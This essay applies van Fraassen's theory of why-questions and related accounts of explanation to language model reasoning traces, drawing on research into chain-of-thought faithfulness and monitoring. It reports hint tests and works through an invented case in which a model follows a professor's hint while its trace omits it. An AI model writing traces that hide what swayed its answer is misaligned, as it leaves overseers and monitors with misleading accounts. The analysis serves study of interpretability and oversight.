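# Contrastive and pragmatic theories of explanation applied to language model reasoning traces

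## What it would mean for a reasoning trace to be complete

Contrastive and pragmatic theories of explanation are philosophical accounts of what makes a good answer when someone asks why something happened. On a contrastive theory, the person is asking why it happened rather than some alternative, even if they don't state the alternative. On a pragmatic theory, how good an answer is also depends on who is asking and what they want it for. Philosophers have worked on both since the 1970s, mostly with science and everyday talk in mind. The theories can also be applied to language models, many of which write out their reasoning before they answer. People read this reasoning to find out why the model answered as it did, but experiments since 2023 have repeatedly found that it leaves out things that mattered. Whether such an omission is a defect depends on what the reasoning should have contained.

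### Language models and their traces

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. One run of this computation is called a forward pass. The text goes through a stack of layers, and each layer turns the lists of numbers from the layer below into new lists, called hidden states. The software then draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

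A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes before its final answer. Most of the technical literature calls it a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model typically writes that it needs the third side, applies Pythagoras' theorem to get 13 cm, adds up the sides and answers 30 cm. Users can elicit such text by asking a model to think step by step, and developers of reasoning models train the model to reason at length before it answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this training as rewarding the final result and shaping the trace only indirectly, by favoring whatever helps the model reach a well-rewarded answer.

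Customers do not always see the trace. According to the vendor documentation that *Beyond Training* (2026) collects, OpenAI shows them summaries of it, and some of Anthropic's models omit it by default. A summary is a further selection, so it can lack things that the trace contains.

The trace is part of the model's computation. Within one forward pass, information moves only upwards through the layers, so a result computed near the top can return to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back in. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps must pass through the trace at some point, and they compare the trace to working memory. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) describes the same loop more cautiously, noting that later passes have access to the written tokens, but the content of those tokens may be wrong and the later computation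 may ignore it.

Readers also treat the trace as a report. Someone who looks at the triangle example takes the steps as an account of how the model got to 30 cm. But a trace can help a model reach the right answer without being a valid derivation of it, as *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares when a model's internal states settle on an answer with when the answer appears in the text, across nine open-weight models and seven benchmarks. The two times often fail to match, most commonly because the model keeps writing reasoning after it has settled. This measure captures only timing and may miss beliefs that the network encodes in less accessible ways. In the most extreme examples, from experiments reviewed by Barez and colleagues, models solved problems they had previously failed once they could write meaningless filler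 such as rows of dots, which helped them without reporting anything about how they reached the answer.

For reasons like these, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to the name "reasoning trace". They prefer "intermediate tokens", because the usual name implies that the text resembles the steps a person would take and shows what happens inside the model. The objection is fair as a warning, but the name remains in common use, and one can use it as a label for the text before the answer while leaving open how much that text reveals about the model.

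### Faithful, plausible, complete

The standard reference for assessing model explanations, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), predates reasoning models. Jacovi and Goldberg insisted that researchers stop conflating plausibility and faithfulness, two terms they took from earlier work. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They worry about a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation that misrepresents how the model reached that prediction.

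They also invented a system to show that an explanation's usefulness is not evidence of its faithfulness. The system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. People who use it make better decisions because the punctuation highlights look silly and alert them to wrong answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decided. Readers also can't judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone able to see that it matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

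A trace's faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. This definition is graded, following Jacovi and Goldberg, who thought a strictly faithful explanation would probably never be found and called for a standard under which a method could be faithful enough to be useful.

A reasoning trace is complete if it leaves out nothing its reader needs. Most of the difficulty is in specifying what the reader needs, which this definition does not do. Researchers also disagree about how completeness relates to faithfulness. Barez and colleagues make it one of four conditions on a faithful trace, along with the steps causally affecting the answer, the answer depending on the steps, and the reasoning being sound. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, treat incompleteness and unfaithfulness as different faults, because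 a text can omit something without misdescribing anything. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), which deals with AI-written explanations of things other than the writing model's own computation, similarly distinguishes leaving out detail, which makes an explanation less complete, from asserting reasons that were not there, which is misrepresentation.

### The naive standard

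The simplest standard is that a trace is complete if it names everything that influenced the answer. No readable text meets this standard, but it has the advantage of making completeness depend only on the model and the text, not on who is reading.

One reason a reasoning trace may be incomplete is that text has less capacity than a model's hidden states. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) puts a written token at about 15 bits and a single hidden state, made up of 2,560 numbers of 16 bits each, at 40,960 bits, roughly 2,700 times as much. This ratio doesn't measure how much relevant information is lost, because a model need not fill that capacity with anything that matters. According to *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a hidden state may represent several plausible next steps, or real uncertainty between them, before the model commits to a word, but the trace shows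 only the word.

A complete trace is also hard to write because prose goes one step at a time, while a transformer (the network design behind nearly all leading models) does many things at once. Barez and colleagues suggest that a model given 24 ÷ 3 may recall the result as a memorised fact, place it in the eight times table and compute the division, all in parallel. A single narrative describes only one of these routes. They acknowledge that much of the direct evidence comes from smaller models, though large and small models share the design they blame.

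Lengthening the trace does not help it meet the naive standard. If the model uses its trace, whatever influenced a token of the trace also influenced the answer. Each sentence added to cover an omission takes further forward passes, and the trace would have to name the influences on those too, so omissions accumulate faster than the trace can cover them.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, observe that articulating every influence in full would amount to transcribing the entire forward pass. Such a numerical transcript would meet the naive standard of completeness but explain nothing. Even Barez and colleagues, who are among the sharper critics of traces as explanations, accept that a faithful trace need not put every internal computation into words.

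Some selection is therefore unavoidable, and what needs settling is which selections are adequate. Several proposals are on offer:

- Barez and colleagues ask for all the "critical" causal aspects of the answer.
- Bürger and colleagues ask for the "key" influential factors, and admit that which factors count as key is underspecified.
- Zaman and Srivastava suggest enough detail for an outside observer to reproduce the model's prediction. They note that a trace can manage this and still not mention a cue in the prompt that swayed the model.
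- *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) asks that the trace capture all the information in the prompt that is relevant to the answer, so that nothing in the prompt reaches the answer by a route that bypasses the trace.

The information-flow proposal comes closest to a standard that doesn't depend on a reader. Taken strictly, though, it brings back the naive standard for everything in the prompt, because even a stray comma that shifts a probability slightly is relevant to the answer. Any workable version therefore needs a cut-off. Bürger and colleagues score a factor only when its presence raises the rate of the answer in question by more than 0.08, partly for statistical reasons and partly because a tiny effect may only have decided a case that was already close. That is sensible, but nothing inside the network marks 0.08 as the point at which an influence starts to matter, so someone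 has to choose the cut-off with a purpose in mind.

### Three ways completeness could depend on the reader

Ordinary explanations have the same problem, and people routinely cope with it. Someone who asks why a window broke doesn't want the history of glass. Many philosophers have held that the question determines what belongs in the explanation, and their work suggests three claims about traces. The first uses two terms from that literature. In "why P rather than Q?", P is the fact, or what happened, and Q is the foil, the alternative it is compared with.

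- **Foil-relative:** whether a trace is complete depends on which alternative answer the reader is comparing the model's answer with.
- **Interest-relative:** whether a trace is complete depends on what the asker wants to know, given what they know already.
- **Oversight-relative:** whether a trace is complete depends on the task, the competence and the stakes of whoever is overseeing the model.

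It is easy to hear these as one vague thought about context, but they can vary separately. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, borrow a stock example for the foil. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may ask why Adam did it and not someone else, or why he ate the apple and not something else. The event is the same and the answers are different. (The full set of alternatives that a question has in view is its contrast class, a notion from Bas van Fraassen.)

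In another of their examples, Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, meaning why she is tanned and not as pale as before, and she replies that she has just been in Rome. Her reply satisfies him if he can work out that it was sunny and she spent time outdoors. It fails if he knows that it rained in Rome all week, or if he already knew about the trip. So an answer can be enough for one asker and too little for another, even when the foil is the same. Askers also have different purposes. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists learning from an explanation, checking the explainer, teaching, assigning blame and persuading, and a text that serves for learning may be useless for assigning blame.

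An overseer's needs can differ from her curiosity. A reviewer whose job is to stop answers that rest on deference to authority, for example, needs the trace to reveal such deference even if she never wonders about it. The overseer's competence also matters. A monitor is a person or a second model that reads traces to detect some specified behaviour, and Bürger and colleagues adopt a definition of monitorability as the monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of the model's actions. By that definition, a trace can be enough for an expert monitor but not for a weak one looking for the same thing. The stakes matter too, and *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* holds that the more critical the decision, the less an explanation may leave out. An overseer may also need less than a curious reader does. Korbak and colleagues call traces incomplete representations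 of the reasoning process but still consider them a valuable layer of safety.

One can accept some of these claims and reject others. The foil-relative claim is the mildest, because the foil is part of the question. Someone who accepts only this claim can say that a fully stated question has the same correct answer for everybody. Harding and colleagues remark that most philosophers grant the role of alternatives, and that pragmatic theories add a stronger claim about what prompted the question and what would satisfy the asker. One can also reject all three claims. If interpretability researchers found a way to rank causes by importance without reference to a reader, completeness might turn out to be a fact about the model.

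### An invented example

The following case is invented, numbers included. A language model faces a multiple-choice question with four options. The experimenter puts the question once as it stands and once with an extra line in the prompt: "a professor thinks the answer is B". The model's probabilities of giving each answer are:

| Prompt | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
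| With the hint | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Experiments known as hint tests use prompts very similar to this one. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) told models that a Stanford professor thought a particular option was correct, after finding that a user's opinion influenced current models less. Zaman and Srivastava used the same technique.

In the invented case, the hint moves 0.45 of probability from C to B and leaves A and D unchanged. Bürger and colleagues provide a way to measure how much of the rate of B is due to the hint. Their measure is the rate of B with the hint minus the rate without it, divided by the rate with it, which here gives (0.65 − 0.20) / 0.65, or about 0.69. If the model with the hint would reach B unaided no more often than it did without the hint, then the hint helped produce at least 69 of every 100 B answers.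 This figure describes the answers as a group and cannot show whether the hint contributed to any particular one.

With the hint in the prompt, the model answers B. Its trace discusses the subject matter and gives reasons for B and against the other options, but it does not mention the professor. Is the trace complete?

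## Van Fraassen's theory of why-questions and its critics, 1948 to 1987

Whether the trace in the invented example is complete depends on what an answer to "why did the model say B?" must contain. Under the theory of explanation that dominated the philosophy of science in the 1950s and 1960s, this did not depend on who was asking. Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980), which builds on his article *The Pragmatics of Explanation* (1977), proposes an alternative theory, in which an explanation is an answer to a why-question and the question determines what can count as an answer.

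### Explanation as derivation

The older theory goes back to Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). One of their examples is a mercury thermometer in hot water. To explain why the mercury rises, one cites particular conditions (the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury, and it is sitting in hot water) and general laws (mercury and glass expand when heated). Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, wrote the pattern as a deductive argument:

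- **Laws:** L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ
- **Particular facts:** C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ
- **Therefore:** E, the statement describing what happened

Van Fraassen gives a calculation of this form. Someone puts two kilograms of copper at 60 °C into three kilograms of water at 20 °C and asks why both settle at 22.5 °C. The total amount of heat stays the same, so the copper loses as much as the water gains. The specific heats of copper and water are 0.1 and 1, so if T is the final temperature, then 0.1 × 2 × (60 − T) = 1 × 3 × (T − 20), which gives T = 22.5.

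When the laws make an event only probable, Hempel required the premises to give it a high probability. Whether the laws are universal or statistical, an explanation on Hempel's account is an argument, as Wesley Salmon recalls in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (1989). Its completeness depends on whether the premises support the conclusion, not on the reader's judgment.

In "Aspects of Scientific Explanation" (1965), Hempel argued that a concrete event has endlessly many aspects, so no description or explanation of it could be complete. One can explain only why the event had certain stated features. Even for Hempel, then, completeness is relative to the choice of the sentence E. In the invented example, premises that imply "the model answered B" may not imply "the model answered B after considering C".

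A series of counterexamples, many of them from Michael Scriven and Sylvain Bromberger, showed that deriving a fact is not the same as explaining it. The best known concerns a flagpole 100 feet high that casts a shadow 75 feet long. One can derive the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the law that light travels in straight lines, and this derivation explains the length. One can also derive the height of the pole from the length of the shadow and the same angle and law, but nobody would say that the pole is 100 feet high because it has a 75-foot shadow. At most, the shadow explains how someone came to know the height.

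Salmon's counterexample was a man who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant. No man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, so the argument that he won't is valid, but the pills are irrelevant to why he doesn't. Some good explanations also supply no good argument. Only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, but few of them do. A doctor can explain a patient's paresis by his syphilis even though the syphilis didn't make it likely. Philip Kitcher traces this example to Scriven.

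A reasoning trace can fail as the pills argument does, by correctly deriving B from true premises that did not influence the model's choice of B.

### From statements to questions

Bromberger studied explanation through why-questions, which he gave the form "Why is it the case that P?" He called P the presupposition of the question. If P is false, the right response is to correct the asker. Fred Dretske, in "Contrastive Statements" (1972), observed that stressing a different word in a sentence can change what an explanation has to address, even though the sentence still reports the same event. Van Fraassen took the point about contrast mainly from unpublished work that Bengt Hansson circulated in 1974.

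Van Fraassen's third reading of the question about Adam and the apple is why Adam *ate* the apple rather than handing it back to Eve untouched. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer to this, but a bad answer to why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, since a pear would also have satisfied his hunger. Bromberger's form is the same for all the readings, so it cannot distinguish them. Van Fraassen therefore wrote the question as "Why P, in contrast to the other members of X?", where X is the contrast class. Speakers seldom state X because the context usually makes it obvious.

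The contrast class also resolves the paresis case. Suppose the mayor's mother asks why her eldest son, of all her sons, has the disease. He had untreated syphilis and his brothers did not, so his syphilis is the answer. Now suppose she has just learned that everyone in his country club has untreated syphilis, and she asks why he, of all the members, has paresis. The syphilis no longer distinguishes him from the others, so her question has no answer.

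*The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions*, a reply to van Fraassen and Alan Garfinkel, disputes that contrast requires a new theory. It argues that the contrastive reading and the older "Why P?" should be equivalent when properly understood. One could, for example, move the contrast into the topic and ask why Adam ate the apple and did not eat a pear. This mostly changes the notation, since the asker must still specify the pear.

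### The triple

Fixing the contrast class still leaves open what kind of answer the asker wants. In van Fraassen's updated version of an example from Aristotle, a father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on, and the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. The reply sounds impudent because the father presumably wanted an answer like "we are expecting company". If the two of them were rewiring the house and the father feared a short circuit, the same reply would be appropriate. In both settings the contrast is between the light being on and being off, but the father is asking about people's purposes in the first and about the wiring in the second.

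A why-question Q is therefore a triple, ⟨Pₖ, X, R⟩:

- **Topic (Pₖ):** the proposition whose truth the asker wants explained.
- **Contrast class (X):** a set of propositions P₁, …, Pₖ, …, which includes the topic and the alternatives to it.
- **Relevance relation (R):** the relation that a proposition must bear to the topic and contrast class to count as the kind of factor the asker wants, such as an earlier event, a standing condition, a motive or a function.

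A direct answer has the form "Pₖ, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Someone who gives this answer claims that the topic Pₖ is true, that the other members of the contrast class X are false, that A is true, and that A bears the relevance relation R to the topic and contrast class. The word "because" expresses only this last claim. Van Fraassen imagines explaining why he got up at seven. If someone wants the events that led up to it, he got up because the milkman's clatter woke him. If someone wants a motive, he should reply that he had no real reason and got up from force of habit. He would then mention the clatter without saying "because", since it isn't a motive.

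It follows from the form of a direct answer that a why-question presupposes three things:

- The topic is true.
- Nothing else in the contrast class is true.
- At least one proposition that bears R to the topic and contrast class is true.

An audience brings to a question a body of accepted theory and factual information, which van Fraassen calls K. The question arises if K implies that the topic alone is true in its contrast class, and K does not imply that any presupposition is false. K need not contain the answer. Medical researchers can't say why one patient with syphilis gets paresis and another does not, but they hope to find out, so the question arises for them. The criterion also explains how people can reject a question without being evasive. Physicists can't say why a uranium atom decayed at this moment and not a minute later. They believe that their theory leaves nothing out and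 that nothing could answer the question, so they reject it.

Some questions about language models are like the physicists' questions. The model in the invented example sometimes answers B and sometimes C to the same hinted prompt because its tokens are sampled at random. The question of what in the prompt made one run end in B and another in C does not arise, since both runs had the same prompt. A trace is not incomplete because it leaves that question unanswered.

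### What "complete" means in the theory

Van Fraassen uses "complete" in a technical sense that he adapted from Nuel Belnap's logic of questions. A direct answer gives exactly the information requested, and a complete answer is any response that implies a direct answer. If someone asks whether one can get to Victoria both by ferry and by plane, "One can do both" is a direct answer. "One can do both, and the ferry ride is not to be missed" is still a complete answer, because it implies the direct one. "One can go by ferry" is a partial answer.

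In this sense, a response is complete only relative to a question, and van Fraassen denied that there is a larger kind of completeness independent of questions. He rejected the idea that an omniscient being would have the complete explanation of an event, of which humans grasp only parts. If such a being has no particular interests, no why-questions arise for it, and it has no explanations in the human sense. If it does have interests, its questions depend on context just as human ones do. It always has the information to answer whatever anyone asks, but that information is not itself an explanation. Similarly, a numerical transcript of everything a model computed might contain the information needed to answer any question about the model's output, but the transcript would not itself be an answer.

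Van Fraassen also argues that collecting all the answers would not produce a complete explanation. His example, taken from Norwood Russell Hanson, is a fatal car crash. A physician gives the cause of death as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defect in the brakes and a civic planner as tall shrubbery at the turning. The planner treats the car as given and considers what would have happened with a clear view, while the carriage-builder treats the road as given and considers what would have happened with better brakes. Nobody can do both at once, because each holds fixed what the other varies.

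This shows that the answers do not merge into a single answer. They can still be listed side by side, as in an accident report, so the argument applies only to a collection presented as the answer to one all-embracing question.

### Testing an answer

A direct answer can still be poor, so van Fraassen added three ways to evaluate "because A". He was less confident in these than in the triple.

The simplest way to evaluate an answer is to ask how probable A is. If K implies that A is false, the audience rules the answer out. Otherwise K gives A some probability, which the audience can compare with the probabilities of other candidates.

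Van Fraassen then asked how far A favours the topic over the rest of the contrast class. The audience already knows that the topic is true, so its probability relative to everything they know is 1, and no answer could raise it. For this test they must therefore use only part of K, which he calls K(Q). It contains general theories about the subject and some further facts, but nothing that implies the topic. They compare the probabilities across the contrast class given K(Q) alone with the probabilities after adding A. The best possible answer, together with K(Q), implies that the topic is true and every alternative is false. A weaker answer can still do well if it shifts probability from the alternatives towards the topic.

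The shift is relative, so a good answer may lower the probability of what it explains. Van Fraassen gives a schematic case with 1,000 alternatives, of which E₁ happened. Before the answer, E₁ and nine others have a probability of 0.099 each, and the remaining 990 have about 0.00001 each. After it, E₁ has 0.090 and each of the other 999 has about 0.001. E₁ is slightly less probable than before, but it was tied with nine alternatives and is now about 99 times as probable as any other.

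The direction of the shift matters, though, as an example from Nancy Cartwright shows. Someone sprays poison ivy with a defoliant that kills 90 per cent of the plants. The spraying explains why a dead plant is dead, but it doesn't explain why a surviving plant is alive, even though it changed that plant's chances. This is a problem for Salmon's early theory, on which any factor that changes the probability of an event helps explain it. The favouring test avoids the problem because the spraying shifts probability towards the plant's death.

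The remaining test compares the answer with other possible answers to the same question. A rival may be more probable, favour the topic more strongly, or make the answer irrelevant. At one university, women had a lower admission rate than men, so "Janet is a woman" seemed to help explain why Janet was not admitted. The overall rates differed because women applied more often to departments that admitted few people; within each department, the rates for men and women were about the same. Once one knows that Janet applied in history, her sex makes no further difference to her chances. In the theory's terms, the department screens off her sex, so it is the better answer. Screening off counts against an answer only if the screening fact also answers the question asked. For example, the fact that Paul murdered Peter in some way or other may make the blow to Peter's head statistically irrelevant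 to his death, but it doesn't answer someone who asks for the mechanical cause, so it doesn't count against the blow as an answer.

Van Fraassen gave no formula for weighing the tests against each other and doubted that one would be worth having. He could say little about how people select K(Q) from K. He also left that selection to context, which left the theory open to criticism.

### The tower and its shadow

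Contrast alone does not solve the flagpole problem. Whatever other heights we compare with the pole's 100 feet, the length of the shadow and the angle of the sun still imply that the pole is 100 feet high. Van Fraassen attributed the asymmetry to relevance. People who ask why a pole has a certain height usually want to know how it came to have that height, and the shadow played no part in that. If this is correct, a change of context should sometimes reverse the asymmetry, and he wrote a short story to show that it can.

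The narrator is having tea on a terrace with an old French nobleman, the Chevalier, when the shadow of a tower reaches towards them. The narrator asks why the tower must have such a long shadow. The Chevalier replies that he built the tower in 1930 in honour of Marie Antoinette, who would have been 175 years old that year, and made it 175 feet high. The height and the course of the sun determine the length of the shadow.

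That night a housemaid tells the narrator a different story. The tower marks the spot where the Chevalier killed a maid he had loved to the point of madness. He had vowed that at every sunset the tower's shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, so in her version the shadow explains why the tower had to be so high.

The story is convincing as an account of a purpose, but the reversal is weaker than it looks. The tower is so high because the Chevalier wanted a shadow of a certain length, and he wanted this before either the tower or the shadow existed. Van Fraassen partly concedes this when he describes the relevant factor in the second version as a person's desires. So the story shows that "why is the tower so high?" can ask for different kinds of cause, but not that an effect explains its own cause in the right context. According to Lloyd and Anderson's *Empiricism,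 Objectivity, and Explanation* (1993), Kitcher and Salmon seemed willing to accept that the story describes a context in which a strange explanation is acceptable, but denied that it solved the problem of asymmetry.

### Kitcher and Salmon's objection

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon, in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987), argued that the theory lets almost anything explain almost anything. One can reconstruct the argument from the definitions:

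1. A proposition A is relevant to a question just in case it bears R to the topic and contrast class.
2. The definition of a question puts no restriction on R, so any relation will do.
3. Take two unrelated truths, for example that Paris is in France (A) and that John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 (P). Let X contain P and the false propositions that he died on other days of that year. Let R be a relation that A bears to P and X, and that nothing else bears to anything.
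4. The presuppositions of this question are all true. Kennedy died on that day and no other, and the one relevant proposition is true. For anyone who knows these facts, the question arises.
5. The only direct answer is therefore that Kennedy died on 22 November, and not on another day, because Paris is in France.

This answer passes two of the tests because it is certainly true and has no rivals, since nothing else bears R. It ought to fail the favouring test, because the location of Paris makes no difference to when Kennedy died. But the context determines K(Q), and a perverse context could put into it the statement "either Paris is not in France, or Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 and on no other day". That statement is true and does not by itself imply that he died on that date, but it does when combined with the location of Paris, so the answer gets the highest possible rating.

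Kitcher and Salmon also gave a less artificial case, in which R is astral influence. The answer describes the positions of the stars and planets, and the date of Kennedy's death may follow from this description and astrological theory. The description is true and consistent with everything scientists accept, so Kitcher and Salmon held that van Fraassen had no grounds for rejecting the answer. They thought he should reject the question instead, because twentieth-century scientists do not recognise astral influence as a relevance relation.

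Kitcher and Salmon then presented van Fraassen with a dilemma. As an empiricist, he held that accepting a theory involves believing only that it fits the observable facts, and that whatever explanatory power adds is a matter of how people use the theory. If he leaves the relevance relation R unrestricted, anything can count as an explanation. If he restricts R to genuine relevance relations, they argued, he must admit that theories have an objective virtue besides fitting the observable facts, which he wanted to deny.

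### Replies on van Fraassen's behalf

Lloyd and Anderson, following a 1992 talk by Alan Richardson, replied that the critics had overlooked a restriction in van Fraassen's text. Before he introduces the triple, van Fraassen writes that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Context therefore selects only among factors that accepted science counts as relevant, so he would reject the question about astral influence for the same reason as his critics. Lloyd and Anderson note that Kitcher and Salmon quoted the passage but took it to apply only to the evaluation of answers, when it should have ruled out the question before any answers were evaluated.

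Van Fraassen states the restriction in the book but doesn't include it in his definitions. The astrological question does arise under his formal conditions, since K implies that Kennedy died on that date and does not imply that the planets were somewhere else. While explaining the relevance relation, van Fraassen also remarks that a request for the events leading up to something allows answers that cite witches' spells, because evaluation comes later. This remark is hard to reconcile with the claim that he would reject such questions at the start.

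Van Fraassen's theory has a better defence at the evaluation stage. If the audience draws K(Q) from accepted science, the positions of the planets do not raise the probability that Kennedy died on 22 November rather than any other day, so the answer is worthless even though it is true and relevant by the asker's own strange standard. The answer that cites the location of Paris is also worthless, provided that K(Q) excludes the rigged statement. This defence therefore also needs a restriction, on K(Q) instead of R, which he did not supply.

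On the other side of the dilemma, Lloyd and Anderson denied that an empiricist loses anything by accepting the restriction. Salmon had hoped to add objectivity to the pragmatic theory by borrowing Peter Railton's ideal explanatory text, a full account of an event, which no one ever writes out. Lloyd and Anderson answered that people can consult such a text only through current science, so they will give, accept and judge explanations by the theories they hold, whatever the text contains.

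They illustrate this with a group of research subjects, one of whom developed lung cancer. Bill asks why that subject developed it and the others did not, and he takes smoking history to be the relevant kind of factor. Jane accepts a theory on which smoking matters and answers that the subject smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick firmly believes that smoking is irrelevant. If he got this belief from a tarot reader, he can't reject Bill's question and can at most say that he doesn't know the answer. He may reject it only if he justifiably holds a scientific theory on which smoking makes no difference.

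The reply succeeds as an account of how people should act given the knowledge they have. A realist such as Salmon would still say that Jane's answer is correct because smoking causes cancer, whatever her community accepts. Lloyd and Anderson concede that their argument doesn't settle this. They think the remaining dispute is about objectivity in general, which a theory of explanation cannot resolve.

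Kitcher and Salmon were right that the triple, read literally, puts no limits on the relevance relation R, but wrong that van Fraassen's view as a whole lets anything explain anything, because he meant science to supply the candidate factors. If science supplies them, context alone cannot determine what counts as an explanation. The asker's interests select among the factors that made a difference, but don't determine which factors those are.

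This limit matters in practice for reasoning traces, because a trace may offer considerations that had no effect on the model's answer. If a reader wants to know which considerations led the model to B, these do not explain it, however well they suit her interests. There is also less accepted theory to draw on than in the smoking case. When nobody has established which parts of a prompt or a trace influence a model's answers, a reader is often in Dick's position after the tarot reading. She may have a view about what is relevant but no scientific basis for it, and the honest response to her why-question is that nobody knows.

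### Two questions about one answer

In the invented example the model answers B, having read that a professor thinks the answer is B, and its trace discusses only the subject matter. Suppose two people ask why. A reviewer wants to know whether anything in the prompt besides the question itself swayed the model. A student who has already studied the case for C wants to know what, on the merits, led the model to B and not to A or D. In van Fraassen's terms they ask different questions about the same topic:

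| | The reviewer's question | The student's question |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The model answered B | The model answered B |
| Contrast class | A, B, C, D | A, B, D |
| Relevance relation | Something in the prompt, other than the question itself, that influenced the answer | A consideration about the subject matter that influenced the answer |
| A good answer | Because the prompt said that a professor thinks the answer is B | Because of the points in the trace that count for B and against A and D |

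The reviewer's answer passes the tests. The hint was in the prompt, it moved probability from C to B, and the prompt contained no competing influence of the kind she asked about. The student's answer also passes if the points in the trace influenced the model and are why it preferred B to A and D even without the hint. But if the student adds C to her contrast class, those points are no longer a good answer, because the model usually chose C without the hint. The trace therefore contains a complete answer to the student's original question but no answer to the reviewer's.

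If the model had written a longer trace that mentioned both the professor and the subject matter, it would have answered each question completely, but van Fraassen's theory does not define completeness for the two questions together. Combining them into a single question would not change this. Suppose someone asks why the model chose B out of all four options and will accept either kind of influence. A direct answer needs only one relevant truth, so a trace that mentions the subject matter and omits the professor would again count as a complete answer. The favouring test would rank it below an answer that cites the professor, but the theory does not require a trace to give both.

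In Belnap's logic, an asker can request a complete list of the items of a certain kind. Van Fraassen's triple has no separate component for this demand, so an asker who wants every influence must include it in the relevance relation. For example, she could accept only a list of everything in the prompt that raised the rate of B by more than a stated amount. A trace could then meet or fail her standard, but she would have to choose both the kind of influence and the amount.

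## Railton, Lewis and Lipton: a full causal history and the contrast that selects from it, 1981 to 1999

Peter Railton and David Lewis held that every event has a complete explanation, whether or not anyone asks for it, and that people who explain the event give small parts of it. Van Fraassen, writing at about the same time, denied that an event has a complete explanation apart from anyone's question about it. Peter Lipton agreed with Lewis that we explain an event by giving its causes, and worked out how the contrast in a question determines which causes to give.

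### The ideal explanatory text

Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, began with events that happen by chance. His main example is a nucleus of uranium-238 that emits an alpha particle during some interval. The nucleus has a fixed probability of doing this, 1 − exp(−λτ), where τ is the length of the interval and λ is a constant for that kind of nucleus. For Railton, explaining the decay fully means deriving this probability law from quantum theory, adding that the nucleus was uranium-238 and that no outside radiation reached it, deducing its probability of decaying, and noting that it did decay. The last step doesn't follow from the others, because the decay happens by chance. Unlike Hempel, Railton set no minimum on the probability, so even a very improbable event can have a full explanation.

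Scientists rarely give a full explanation. They say that a Geiger counter is clicking because the rock beside it contains uranium, or that a lobster is blue because of a rare random mutation. Railton wanted to count such remarks as explanations without drawing a line between explanations and everything else, so he proposed a continuum. At the top is what he called the ideal explanatory text, which contains everything a full explanation would, and at the bottom are statements that give no information about this text. A statement carries explanatory information to the extent that it would help someone who understands its terms, but doesn't know the ideal text, to answer questions about what the text contains. The remark about uranium gives one central feature of the text. The remark about the lobster ranks higher because it names the process and gives a rough idea of the probability, and textbook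 accounts rank higher still.

For an ordinary causal process, the ideal text would describe every cause in the network that led to the event, the links between these causes and the mechanisms involved, and it would include a derivation of all the laws that govern them. The text is infinite if time has no beginning or can be divided without end. According to Railton, scientists want to be able to produce any part of the text when they need it, rather than to write all of it, and they divide the work. A chemist may not care how her reagents came into being, but a cosmologist may, and a geologist may study how they came to be spread over the earth's surface.

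An explanation can also give information about the text without naming a cause. If an account of the First World War implies that a world war would have happened even without the bomb in Sarajevo, it reveals that the outcome did not depend much on how things started. If a language model wrote "I would have answered B without the professor's opinion", it would be making a claim of this kind, which could be true or false.

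The theory's weak point is its notion of an amount of information, which Railton admitted he could not define satisfactorily. He also admitted that his proposal lets in trivial cases, such as learning that the ideal text for an alpha decay is more than a hundred words long. He put these at the bottom of the continuum, but the problem also affects statements that are not trivial. One statement is at least as informative as another if it implies the other, but often neither implies the other. "The prompt mentioned a professor" and "the model found C implausible" may both be true, and the existence of an ideal text does not settle which tells a reader more.

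### Causal histories

Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. His example is a car crash. The icy road, the bald tyre, the drunk driver, the blind corner and the approaching car all helped cause it. Each of these had its own causes, and other events came between them and the crash, such as a swerve, a skid and a misjudged use of the brake. The history also includes things that hardly anyone would mention, such as the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother.

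Van Fraassen had used a car crash to argue that the physician's, the barrister's and the planner's explanations do not merge into one. Lewis drew nearly the opposite lesson from his own car crash example. He held that people who blame the tyre, the drink or the driver's upbringing disagree only about which part of the causal history stands out for some purpose, such as finding something to repair or someone to blame. The history itself contains all three.

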